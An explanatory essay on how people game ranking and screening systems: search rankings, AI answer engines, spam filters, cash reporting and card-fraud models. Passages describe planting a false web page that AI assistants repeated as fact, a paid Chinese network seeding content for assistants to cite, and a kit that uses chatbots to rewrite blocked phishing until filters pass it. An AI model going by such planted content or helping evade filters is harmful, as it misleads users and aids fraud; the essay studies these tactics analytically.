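In the months around Christmas 2010, the American department store J.C. Penney ranked first on Google for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and dozens of other searches. It outranked Samsonite's own website for "Samsonite carry on luggage". The New York Times asked Doug Pierce, an expert in online search, to find out why. According to The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets*, Pierce found 2,015 pages on which phrases such as "casual dresses" or "little black dress" linked directly to Penney's page for dresses. Many were on sites unrelated to clothes, including two whose addresses suggested nuclear engineering and Bulgarian property. The Times concluded that someone had paid for thousands of such links.

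In February 2011 Google's staff lowered Penney's search rankings by hand. Penney ranked first for Samsonite luggage at 7 pm on a Wednesday and 71st two hours later. It also fell from first to 68th for "living room furniture."

Google could undo months of gaming in an evening, but it had not detected the gaming on its own. Matt Cutts, the head of its web spam team, said that Google had caught Penney's site breaking its guidelines three times before but had missed this campaign. Penney may well have gained more than it lost, since it kept its top positions through the Christmas shopping season. The advertising network Chitika had found that the first result received 34% of Google's traffic on average, about twice as much as the second.

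Penney denied that it had authorised or known about the links, and fired its search consultants. Such a denial could be true, because a site cannot control who links to it. A search engine that punishes sites for suspicious links therefore risks punishing one whose competitor may have bought the links to harm it. But if the search engine only ignores suspicious links, people who buy them risk no more than the purchase price.

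### Where optimisation becomes gaming

Malte Ziewitz, who did fieldwork among search engine optimisation (SEO) consultants in the United Kingdom, used the Penney case to question what people mean by "gaming the system". Consultants have to adjust their clients' websites to rank well, but the search engine may penalise sites they adjust too much. The guidelines don't settle every case, so consultants must judge for themselves how far they can go. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises Ziewitz's argument that this "ethical work" is a normal part of dealing with a ranking system and that dividing users into good and bad is too simple. Kozlowska asks, for example, whether trading links is acceptable if buying them is not, and whether a struggling small business should have more latitude than a large retailer.

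Google's current policies leave room for interpretation. Exchanging links counts as spam if it is "excessive". A site may sell links if it tags them so that they don't affect rankings. A newspaper may publish shopping articles by outsiders, but not if the articles are there mainly to benefit from the newspaper's own high ranking. If a newspaper breaks that rule, Google may manually demote the articles for searchers in most of the world, but for those in the European Economic Area it may instead rank the articles separately from the rest of the site.

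Ziewitz's argument fits these borderline cases better than it fits a link to a dress shop at the bottom of an unrelated website. Miller, Milli and Hardt's definition of improvement also provides a test that doesn't depend on the guidelines, which is whether a change made the page more useful. By that test, making a page load faster would be an improvement even if the owner cared only about its ranking. Buying a link would be gaming, whether or not Google allowed it.

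### Spam in product reviews

Search engines changed their formulas many times after the Penney case. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they handled low-quality product reviews. Many review sites earn a commission when readers click on their affiliate links or buy something through them. The researchers ran 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They started in August 2022 and repeated the searches about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, collecting the top 20 results each time. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that relies on the BM25 ranking formula and that website owners have little reason to game.

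Affiliate links appeared on about 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% from Bing, 41% from DuckDuckGo and 18% from ChatNoir, but on only 2.35% of the web pages in the collection that ChatNoir searches. Good reviews carry affiliate links too, so these pages were not all spam. The commercial search engines were also better at identifying queries such as "best anvils" as requests for reviews, which accounts for some of the difference.

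Bevendorff and colleagues classified the websites that appeared most often in search results and judged 9% of those on Startpage to be spam, compared with 23% on Bing, 31% on DuckDuckGo and 3% on ChatNoir. Higher-ranked pages on the commercial search engines also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. The two people who classified the sites disagreed about a quarter of them, often over whether a site was a magazine or a "review farm" that existed to collect clicks.

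Google made eleven substantial changes to its rankings during the study. Spam sites often disappeared or lost ground within two weeks of a change, and the most heavily commercial pages had fewer affiliate links. The number of links then crept up again until the next change. Google's results ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, and Bing's, which started out worse, improved a lot. But the text of the pages became more repetitive on all the search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues thought this was most likely a constant struggle, with each side adjusting to the other. The struggle has continued, and Search Engine Roundtable (2026), a trade news site, reported that Google finished rolling out another spam update in June 2026.

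### A false page about hot dogs

Many people now read an answer written by AI instead of a list of search results. An AI assistant with web search turns a user's question into search queries, retrieves some pages and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer and usually links to a few of the pages. A website owner can try to influence which pages the assistant retrieves or what the language model does with them.

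In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little effort it might take to manipulate AI answers. On a personal website with little traffic, Germain published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", an article that described an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked Germain first. Within 24 hours Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as fact. The other chatbots occasionally noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, which seemed to help.

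The subject made the trick easier, because presumably nobody else had ranked journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. An assistant that finds only one page on a subject has nothing to check it against. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a similar article claiming the title, but the AI continued to name Germain. By then several other pages mentioned Germain's supposed victory, including the BBC's own article explaining that it was false. One failed attempt is weak evidence that false claims are easiest to plant on subjects nobody has written about.

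Commercial questions can be nearly as obscure as this one, and Germain found companies influencing AI answers about health products and personal finance. Someone who found the hot dog article through an ordinary search would see that it was on Germain's own website and might suspect bias. Readers of an AI answer can learn this by following the link, but Germain says few do.

### Google's new wording

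Google changed its spam policies on 15 May 2026. They had defined spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems "into ranking content highly". The definition now also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as Schwartz reported in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google described the change as a clarification in its own record, quoted in PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google likewise said after the BBC's investigation that it already enforced these rules, according to Ticong (2026) in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*.

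That reply is plausible, since the policies also allow Google to act against any kind of spam it detects. But the old definition was about ranking, and a page can affect an AI answer without ranking highly in ordinary results. The new wording removes that ambiguity. It doesn't make manipulation easier to detect, and it applies only to Google, whereas Germain's page also manipulated ChatGPT's answers.

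### Does rewriting a page for AI work?

Companies now sell "generative engine optimisation", or GEO, which aims to get a client's website or products into AI answers. Early research published in 2024 by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues suggested that owners could make a page more prominent by adding citations or rewriting it in a more authoritative style. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) lists many newer methods, including some that search automatically for effective edits.

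Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested this kind of rewriting on more than 16,000 documents and 1,900 queries about retail products, video games, books, news, debates and general web questions. For each query, they gave a language model a set of documents, then rewrote one and measured whether the model cited it earlier. Most of the methods were largely ineffective. Moving a document up the list given to the model, as traditional SEO tries to do, worked much better. *What Gets Cited* (2026) compares pairs of sources that differ in one respect, and swaps their order to control for the effect of position.

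Puerto and colleagues also let several website owners use the same method at once. The average gain fell as more of them used it, as one would expect when sources compete for position. If one product moves from fifth place to third, two others each drop a place, and if every seller gains the same advantage, the ranking stays the same.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 real answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. The answers were to commercial questions, mostly about home internet services in the United States. GEO advisers often recommend adding features such as an FAQ or a summary box to a page. Chen and Koudas compared citation counts for pages with and without these features, first across all websites and then within the same website.

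| Feature | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences within websites was statistically significant. The features seem to help in the wider comparison because they are more common on websites that AI assistants cite often for other reasons. For instance, 43% of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites had an FAQ block, compared with 23% on the least-cited quarter. Clients who pay a consultant to copy these features from successful websites would therefore probably see no benefit.

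One property that did matter within websites was how closely the text matched the questions people asked. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question got 15.5% more citations. Matching text more closely to questions could be gaming or improvement. An internet provider that adds a clear, true answer to a common question has made its page more useful.

Among pages of the same website, content explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, while whether ChatGPT's own search retrieved the page explained 32%. ChatGPT writes new search queries for every answer, and the pages it retrieves rarely match Google's or Bing's results for the same queries. Website owners can't see these queries, and the pages ChatGPT cites keep changing. AI assistants also rely on what their models learned in training. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand,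 no page supported the mention, and editing a website can't directly change that.

The study is observational, so pages on the same website might differ in ways that Chen and Koudas did not measure. They also used small versions of the models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, and larger ones may behave differently. But their results agree with those of Puerto and colleagues on the main point, that retrieval matters more than the style of the text.

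### A paid network in China

If retrieval matters most, a company could focus on filling the sites that AI assistants search with content promoting it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced a network that does this for paying clients in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a generative engine optimization (GEO) vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the other clients those accounts named to find more accounts promoting them, and repeated the process. They kept only the accounts that showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients or sharing titles with other accounts.

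Researchers analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms, with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. Most of the clients being promoted sold ordinary products such as skincare, dietary supplements and bicycles. The accounts often had names that suggested news outlets or experts, but the median account on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, had only nine followers, so people were evidently not the main audience. A typical article contained a question about which brand of liver tablets was best, followed by a ranking with the client at the top. Buyers might put the same kind of question to an AI assistant.

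Tang and colleagues then asked nine Chinese and American assistants for recommendations in nine product categories. The researchers could retrieve 1,580 of the pages the assistants cited, and accounts in the network had written 4.5% of them. The share rises to 20% if it includes copies on other sites and every page that names the client, though some of those pages were genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited the network most often. Network accounts had written 18% of the pages it cited, largely because it often cites Baidu's own publishing platform. They had written none of the pages ChatGPT cited.

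In a second test with 14 clients, the assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in that category in 68%. The client figure is high for lesser-known brands, but it does not show that the articles caused it, since some of the brands were popular anyway. Clients that published more articles were not named more often, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 14. When Tang and colleagues asked the assistants whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending the company.

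The network adapted when it attracted attention. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed how a generative engine optimization service had, within days, made major AI assistants recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind. Ranked lists were the broadcast's main example. Rankings fell from 50% of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles framed as buyers' questions became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall.

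One client, a bicycle brand, had promoted itself as the king in a ranking of "one king and four queens". In early September 2026, many of its articles suddenly began warning readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing. The change coincided with a regulator's bulletin against GEO marketing, but Tang and colleagues could not establish that the bulletin caused it. A filter trained to recognise rankings would have missed the new articles, so the researchers recommend looking for coordination between accounts instead. Accounts in the network tended to promote the same client in the same weeks, and many copied an article to another platform within an hour.

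### What search shows about secrecy

Brin and Page published the PageRank formula, but Google has kept its later formulas largely secret and changed them often. People have gamed both the original formula and the later ones, partly because anyone can see a search engine's decisions. A website owner can change a page, repeat a search and see whether the page has moved in the rankings, and a consultant can compare the results for many clients. A lender gives a rejected borrower far less information.

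Google hides how much each ranking factor counts much better than it hides the factors themselves. Search optimisers know that links and relevant text matter, and Google publishes advice on what it looks for. Bevendorff and colleagues based their measures of optimisation partly on that advice. Paid links to J.C. Penney's site raised its rankings even though whoever bought them presumably did not know Google's formula.

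Secrecy and frequent changes seem to make the rewards of gaming less certain. Spam sites often vanished after Google changed its rankings, and Chen and Koudas found that the pattern of which pages ChatGPT cited had mostly changed after ten weeks. We can't tell how much more gaming there would have been under a public formula, because no search engine of Google's size has used one.

The uncertainty also affects some people more than others. The Chinese network could spread its risk over nearly two thousand accounts, and more than half of those that joined in 2025 had published no promotional articles in the study's last 60 days. A business with a single website can't replace it as easily if an experiment goes wrong, and the consultants Ziewitz studied make part of their living from such businesses' caution.

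## How do spammers and fraudsters adapt to the models that screen them?

A spammer whose message is filtered can send another for almost nothing, whereas a business that Google demotes may lose most of its customers. Unlike most borrowers and website owners, spammers and payment fraudsters hardly ever deserve the decision they want, so the rule-maker would like to reject them all and needn't worry about which of their changes are improvements. But it can't reject everything that looks suspicious, because that would also block some honest people's messages and payments.

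### How a spam filter adds up words

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes spending about six months writing filter rules by hand. Simple rules worked well at first. Blocking every email that contained the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and only 1.2% of the legitimate email. But the last few per cent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. Graham then had a program count the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones to estimate how strongly each word pointed to spam. The new filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate email, though it filtered only one person's mail.

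Graham's program was a variant of naive Bayes, which became the standard method. For a message containing the words $w_1, w_2, \dots$, a naive Bayes filter calculates

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{words})}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}.$$

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then adds or subtracts evidence. The method is "naive" because it treats every word as a separate clue, even though words like "claim" and "prize" tend to appear together.

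In the invented example below, half of all email is spam, so the first term is zero. The points are base-10 logarithms, so a word with +1 is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate email.

| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate email containing it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 10% | 0.5% | +1.3 |
| claim | 8% | 0.8% | +1.0 |
| thanks | 5% | 25% | −0.7 |
| Thursday | 2% | 10% | −0.7 |
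| draft | 0.5% | 5% | −1.0 |

A message with "prize" and "claim" scores 2.3, which means the odds that it is spam are 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. Graham blocked anything above 90%. If the spammer adds "thanks" and "Thursday", the probability falls to 89% and the message gets through. Adding "draft" lowers it to 44%. A person would see that the message is still about a prize, but the formula gives a word the same weight whether or not it relates to the offer.

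One spam message got past Graham's filter in this way by accident. The filter looked at the fifteen most telling words in each message, and in this one only "guarantee", "prices" and "cgi" pointed to spam. The other twelve included the names of programming languages and of Graham's friend Morris. Graham wasn't very worried, because those words wouldn't help a message get past most other people's filters. If every user had a filter trained on their own email, spammers wouldn't know which words to add. He expected that they would have to send messages too bland to sell anything, and that many would eventually give up.

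### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

Spammers didn't give up, and began adding innocent words on purpose. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game. The filter starts out as an ordinary naive Bayes filter that takes no account of manipulation. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that will get each message through, and makes them if they cost less than the message is worth. The filter then adjusts to that strategy. (Hardt and colleagues' Jury, by contrast, has to commit to a rule before anyone responds.)

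In the main experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost 1 for each word added, so it could add about 20 words before the losses cancelled the gain. The filter gained 1 point for every correct decision and lost 1 for every spam message it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate email, depending on the version of the experiment.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the 481 got through when the penalty for blocking a legitimate email was 10.

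| What the spammer did | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, with longer words costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

A spammer who wants to make as few changes as possible will stop as soon as a message passes, and the adjusted filter exploits this. For each message that looks innocent, it estimates how likely a spammer would be to produce exactly that message by disguising a more blatant one. A message that only just passes is therefore suspicious. The filter had more trouble with spammers who used synonyms, perhaps because synonyms remove incriminating words instead of just outweighing them.

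The ordinary filter had also blocked two legitimate emails, while the adjusted one blocked none when spammers added words. Once most spammers disguise their messages, an email that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be a legitimate one that happens to use words common in spam.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that the filter knows how hard each change is for the spammer to make, and that the spammer knows the filter's word weights and doesn't expect it to adjust. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep playing, the game never settled, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that spammers overused became evidence of spam, so spammers dropped them, which made the words look innocent again a round later.

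### How many words it took

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how well a spammer could do without knowing the word weights. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used logistic regression, which also gives every word a weight but chooses the weights together to separate spam from legitimate email as well as possible. They then calculated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

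| Test messages sent to the filter | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| About 60,000 to 70,000 | 29 | 9 |

Without access to the filter, the spammer's best method was to add words that are common in ordinary writing but rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so many spammers had already tried it. A spammer who could send test messages could find the words that counted most, though this might take tens of thousands of tests. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for someone who planned to send 10 million emails. For a filter that protected only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many.

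Logistic regression was the better filter on ordinary email, missing 31% less spam, but it was much easier to defeat once spammers could test it because it relied heavily on a few words. A rule-maker who compares filters only on undisguised mail could therefore choose the more gameable one. This risk matters more than the exact word counts, because the filters in the study also blocked 10% of the email that users had labelled legitimate. That rate is far too high for a real service, although some of those labels were wrong.

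Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Under the strongest attack, naive Bayes let through 87% of the spam it had previously blocked, and logistic regression let through 99.9%. After retraining on examples of the disguised spam, both filters blocked as much as they had before the attack. The test was preliminary, and it used the same attack for retraining and testing. Lowd and Meek said they assumed, and hoped, that filters could learn faster than spammers could find new words.

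Retraining gives spammers another way to attack a filter, because they write some of the messages it learns from. In 2008, Nelson described experiments on SpamBayes, a filter of the same general kind. An attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless by filling those messages with ordinary words. The filter then treated the words as signs of spam and blocked too much legitimate email. This doesn't benefit the attacker directly, but users may switch such a filter off. One of the two defences in the study greatly reduced the damage.

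### Judging the sender

Spammers choose every word of their messages, so email providers started to keep records on senders, much as search engines had turned from the words on a page to the links pointing to it. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* how Google did this for Gmail. Google counted how much spam and how much legitimate email came from each internet address and domain, and used the counts to calculate a reputation score. Mail from senders with very low scores went straight to the spam folder, regardless of its content. The counts came partly from Google's own classifiers and partly from users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam".

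Judging senders by their reputation made spam filters harder to manipulate. Spammers can easily change the words in a message, but they have to build a good reputation by sending mail that people want, and they can lose it within hours. For reputation to work, a provider also has to know who really sent a message. Google was an early adopter of two authentication systems that check whether a message comes from the domain it appears to come from.

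Spammers then opened thousands of accounts with reputable free email services, including Google's own, to take advantage of those services' reputations. The services asked new users to solve puzzles that computers found difficult, so spammers paid people to solve them or tricked people into doing it. Spammers can also pass authentication checks, which establish where a message came from but not whether the sender is honest. On 1 June 2026 someone sent fraudulent emails to more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). The messages passed the checks because the sender had set up a domain properly and used a legitimate bulk email service. They had no links or attachments to scan, only a request to reply. Some appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for a salary to be paid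 into a new bank account.

User reports are also incomplete. As Taylor and colleagues point out, users only label the filter's mistakes, and many never label anything. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a naive training process will treat most of it as legitimate. Reports are even scarcer for legitimate email that the filter has blocked, because few people look in their spam folders. Google could have encouraged people to look by listing the least suspicious messages first, but that order would have been very useful to spammers who send test messages to their own accounts.

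### AI-written messages in 2025 and 2026

Graham thought spam would always differ in character from a person's ordinary mail. Language models weaken that assumption because they can write a sales pitch or a threat in the style of a colleague's note. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites experiments in which a detector's accuracy fell from 96% on conventional spam to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites tests in which several filters, including Gmail's, became substantially less accurate when a language model reworded phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money.

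Email providers use language models as well. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on 381 emails. It classified 97.25% of them correctly and flagged no legitimate ones. That is impressive for a model not built as a spam filter, but 381 emails are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in 200 could easily make no such mistakes in a test this small, yet still block several of an office worker's legitimate emails each month.

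Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that a language model trained on spam and phishing blocked 20% more spam than before. The model could also review 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day, which shortens the time between a new trick and the filter's response. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. According to Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts.

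A filter that blocks 99.9% of messages still lets through a million of every billion that criminals send. The percentage blocked also rises when criminals send more crude messages that any filter would catch, even if the number of well-made scams getting through stays the same. User reports are less affected by this, but they leave out the scams that people failed to recognise.

Spammers are using a new form of the trick that Lowd and Meek studied. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million phishing emails, sent between April and July 2026, that contained harmless text the recipient couldn't see. The visible text offered expiring gift cards or reward points, while the hidden text consisted of stories and project notes with words like "puppy" and "book". Filters twenty years ago added up a score for each word, so enough innocent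 words could outweigh the suspicious ones. A language model doesn't add up words, but it may still misjudge what an email is about if most of the text is innocent and nothing indicates that the recipient can't see it. Spammers also use language models to write the hidden text, so every copy can be different. Barracuda sells email security and counted only attacks that it had detected, so its figures don't show how often the trick worked. The obvious remedy is to have the filter judge the message as it appears on the recipient's screen.

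Criminals can also automate the testing. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports on a $6,000 kit that tries scam emails against spam filters and has a chatbot rewrite the blocked ones until they pass. Lowd and Meek's imaginary spammer had to send thousands of tests to find good words. Someone who buys the kit can do that kind of trial and error without understanding filters.

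Once a message gets past the filter, spammers still have to persuade the reader, and AI may help more with this than with evasion. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* sent test emails to 7,700 participants. Messages that a language model had tailored to the recipient, using information it found on the web, got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic messages did equally well whether a person or a language model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details rather than better prose. The 2026 evaluation of automated spear phishing found that fully automated messages did as well as those by human experts, with a 54% click rate for both, and estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Personalisation raises response rates, whereas Graham had hoped that falling rates would put spammers out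 of business. It also gives filters fewer copies to compare, because each recipient gets a different message.

None of this has produced an obvious surge in phishing in Microsoft's figures. The company detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026, and the monthly number fell from 2.7 billion to 2.4 billion. One of the largest changes came from Microsoft's disruption in March of Tycoon2FA, a service that rented phishing tools to criminals, rather than from filters. Messages linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million by June, and no other service replaced it at that scale. But criminals adapted in smaller ways. Among phishing emails with QR codes, the share that put the codes in PDF files fell from 79% in April to 58% in June, while Word documents took up most of the difference. Malicious calls through Teams,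 Microsoft's workplace chat service, don't pass through the email filter, and they reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

### Cash deposits under $10,000

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The threshold dates from the early 1970s, and the published rule uses a single feature, the amount of cash. The authorities can't observe whether the money comes from crime, so they use the amount as a proxy. Most reports concern honest people, and a report is not an accusation.

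Someone who wants to keep a bank from reporting a large deposit can split it into several smaller ones. This is a clear case of gaming, because the total and its source stay the same. Banks have to add together the transactions that they know one person made in a day, but they can easily miss deposits made on different days or at different banks. For years it was also unclear whether customers who split their deposits were breaking the law, because only the bank had a duty to report.

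In 1986 Congress made it a crime, known as structuring, to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. The rule remained as easy to game as before, but the law added a possible prison sentence as a deterrent without changing the feature the rule relies on.

To convict someone of structuring, prosecutors have to prove a motive, and the courts struggled with that. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Nevada $160,000 and tried to pay $100,000 of it in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank in a limousine the casino lent him, buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months.

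A ban on gaming can also catch people who aren't gaming. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,000 at a time because the shop's insurance doesn't cover more cash than that. In the early 2010s, federal agents seized the bank accounts of several small businesses that had earned their money legally, because their deposits looked like structuring. The IRS said in 2014 that it would focus on illegally earned money, and Congress wrote that restriction into law in 2019.

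Banks must also report transactions they find suspicious, including apparent structuring, and must not tell the customer. The $10,000 threshold is public, but customers can't see how a bank judges what looks odd. Someone who carefully stays below the threshold may therefore create the pattern that leads the bank to report them.

The Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, and may take account of how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Inflation has greatly reduced the real value of $10,000 since the 1970s, so the rule now covers many more ordinary transactions. The length of a relationship would also be harder to fake than the size of a deposit. But certain money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000 upwards (Blankenship,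 *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026). Splitting a sum to stay under $1,000 takes about ten times as many transactions as staying under $10,000, which makes it more tedious and easier to notice. The lower threshold also produces many more reports on people sending money home.

### Card fraud models and their missing answers

A bank's card-fraud model is almost the opposite of the cash-reporting rule. It uses many features, such as the amount, the shop, the time and the cardholder's habits. The bank keeps the details secret and refits the model to new data. The model scores each payment, and the bank then approves it, declines it or asks the customer to confirm it.

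Fraud is rare, which makes it hard to catch without bothering honest customers. A public dataset of European card payments, used by many researchers, contains 492 frauds among 284,807 payments over two days in September 2013, or 0.17%. A model that approved every payment would be right 99.83% of the time but would catch no fraud. A model that caught 80% of the frauds and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest payments would flag 394 frauds and 2,843 honest payments, so about seven out of eight alerts would be false.

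The bank also finds out late whether it judged a payment correctly. A cardholder may notice a strange payment only on the next statement, and can often dispute it months afterwards. Until then, the payment looks legitimate in the bank's records. If the bank trains a new model on last month's payments, many of the latest frauds will be labelled legitimate, and the model will learn to approve them. Waiting until most disputes have arrived makes the labels more accurate, but the fraud methods in the data will be out of date. Spam filters have the same problem with unreported spam, but an email user can report a message within seconds of opening it.

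When a bank declines a payment, nobody disputes it, so the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. A lender that rejects an applicant has the same problem. The more reliably a model blocks a certain kind of fraud, the fewer confirmed examples of that fraud will be in the next set of training data, and a model retrained only on completed payments could gradually stop detecting it. Banks can fill part of the gap by asking customers whether a declined payment was theirs. They could also let a small random sample of suspicious payments through, but they would lose money on the fraudulent ones.

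Engineers use the word "drift" for changes that make a model's training data a poor guide to the present. Some drift is innocent, like the change in what people buy in December or the move to online shopping during the pandemic. Fraudsters cause another kind by changing their behaviour in response to the model. Dalvi and colleagues observe that standard methods for coping with drift allow for change over time but not for change that depends on the model. This matters because fraudsters' methods, unlike customers' habits, shift towards whatever the model is worst at detecting.

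Fraudsters learn about a secret model from the payments it approves or refuses, and they often try a stolen card on a small purchase before attempting a large one. They can also move to transactions the model doesn't cover. When chips made cards difficult to copy, criminals turned to online shopping, where the chip offers no protection. They can also persuade the account holder to send the money. The payment then comes from the right person on the usual device, so the features that would reveal a thief look normal. The emails of June 2026 that asked for salaries to go to a new account relied on this kind of persuasion.

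It is hard to say how quickly fraud models lose accuracy, because banks have good reasons not to publish such figures. Total fraud losses don't reliably measure this decline, because they also rise when people make more payments or report more fraud, and they include scams that no card model screened.

### People who do not exist

Fraudsters create a synthetic identity by combining real details, such as a child's Social Security number, with an invented name and date of birth. A child has no credit record that might contradict the invented details. There is also no real person behind the identity who will eventually notice and complain, as there is in most identity theft. Once the credit bureaus have a file on the identity, the fraudster can improve it by repaying small loans on time or by being added to a stranger's credit account. When lenders have raised the limits far enough, the fraudster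 borrows as much as possible and disappears.

For most of this time, the credit score accurately reflects the behaviour it measures, because the fraudster does repay the debts. The fraudster is building a good history in order to misuse it once. This costs more and takes longer than renting an old account, and looking more closely at past repayments won't expose it.

Synthetic identities also make the training labels less accurate. No victim calls the bank, so the lender may record the loss as an ordinary unpaid debt. A fraud model trained on those records either learns nothing from the case or learns to classify such customers as legitimate. This misclassification makes synthetic identities hard to count, and any estimate of their total cost depends on how many unpaid debts the estimator decides to count as fraud.

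Checking facts directly can work better than improving the model. Since 2020 American lenders have been able to ask the Social Security Administration, with the applicant's consent, whether a name, Social Security number and date of birth match. Generative AI has weakened a different check, the photograph of an identity document that many banks accept from customers who open accounts online. In November 2024 FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, warned of an increase in suspected cases of criminals using AI to alter or create such images. Forging a passport used to take some skill, so a bank could treat a convincing one as evidence. If software can easily make convincing images, a photograph is only weak evidence of a real document, and the bank has to look for something the applicant can't generate, such as confirmation from the authority that issued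 the document.

### What an attempt costs and what a mistake costs

Spammers and card fraudsters get feedback faster than the companies that screen them. A spammer with an account at the same email provider can see within seconds whether a test message arrived, and a card fraudster learns just as quickly whether a payment went through. The provider has to wait for users to open and report messages, which may take hours, and the campaign of 1 June was over in less than three. A bank may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent, and a lender may wait years to learn that a customer's identity is synthetic.

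Trying to get past a spam filter costs far less than trying to get past a card-fraud model. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 in a million, which spammers could tolerate because sending a message cost them practically nothing. Someone who spent $6,000 on the phishing kit and sent 10 million emails would pay 0.06 cents per email for it. A card fraudster needs a working stolen card for each series of attempts, and a refusal may lead the bank to cancel it. Probing a card model therefore uses up cards that the fraudster had to buy or steal, which probably protects these models at least as much as their secrecy does.

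The cost of blocking an honest user limits how strict either system can be. Let $C$ be the cost of wrongly blocking an honest message or payment, and $L$ the loss from letting a bad one through. Blocking makes sense when the probability $p$ that it is bad satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

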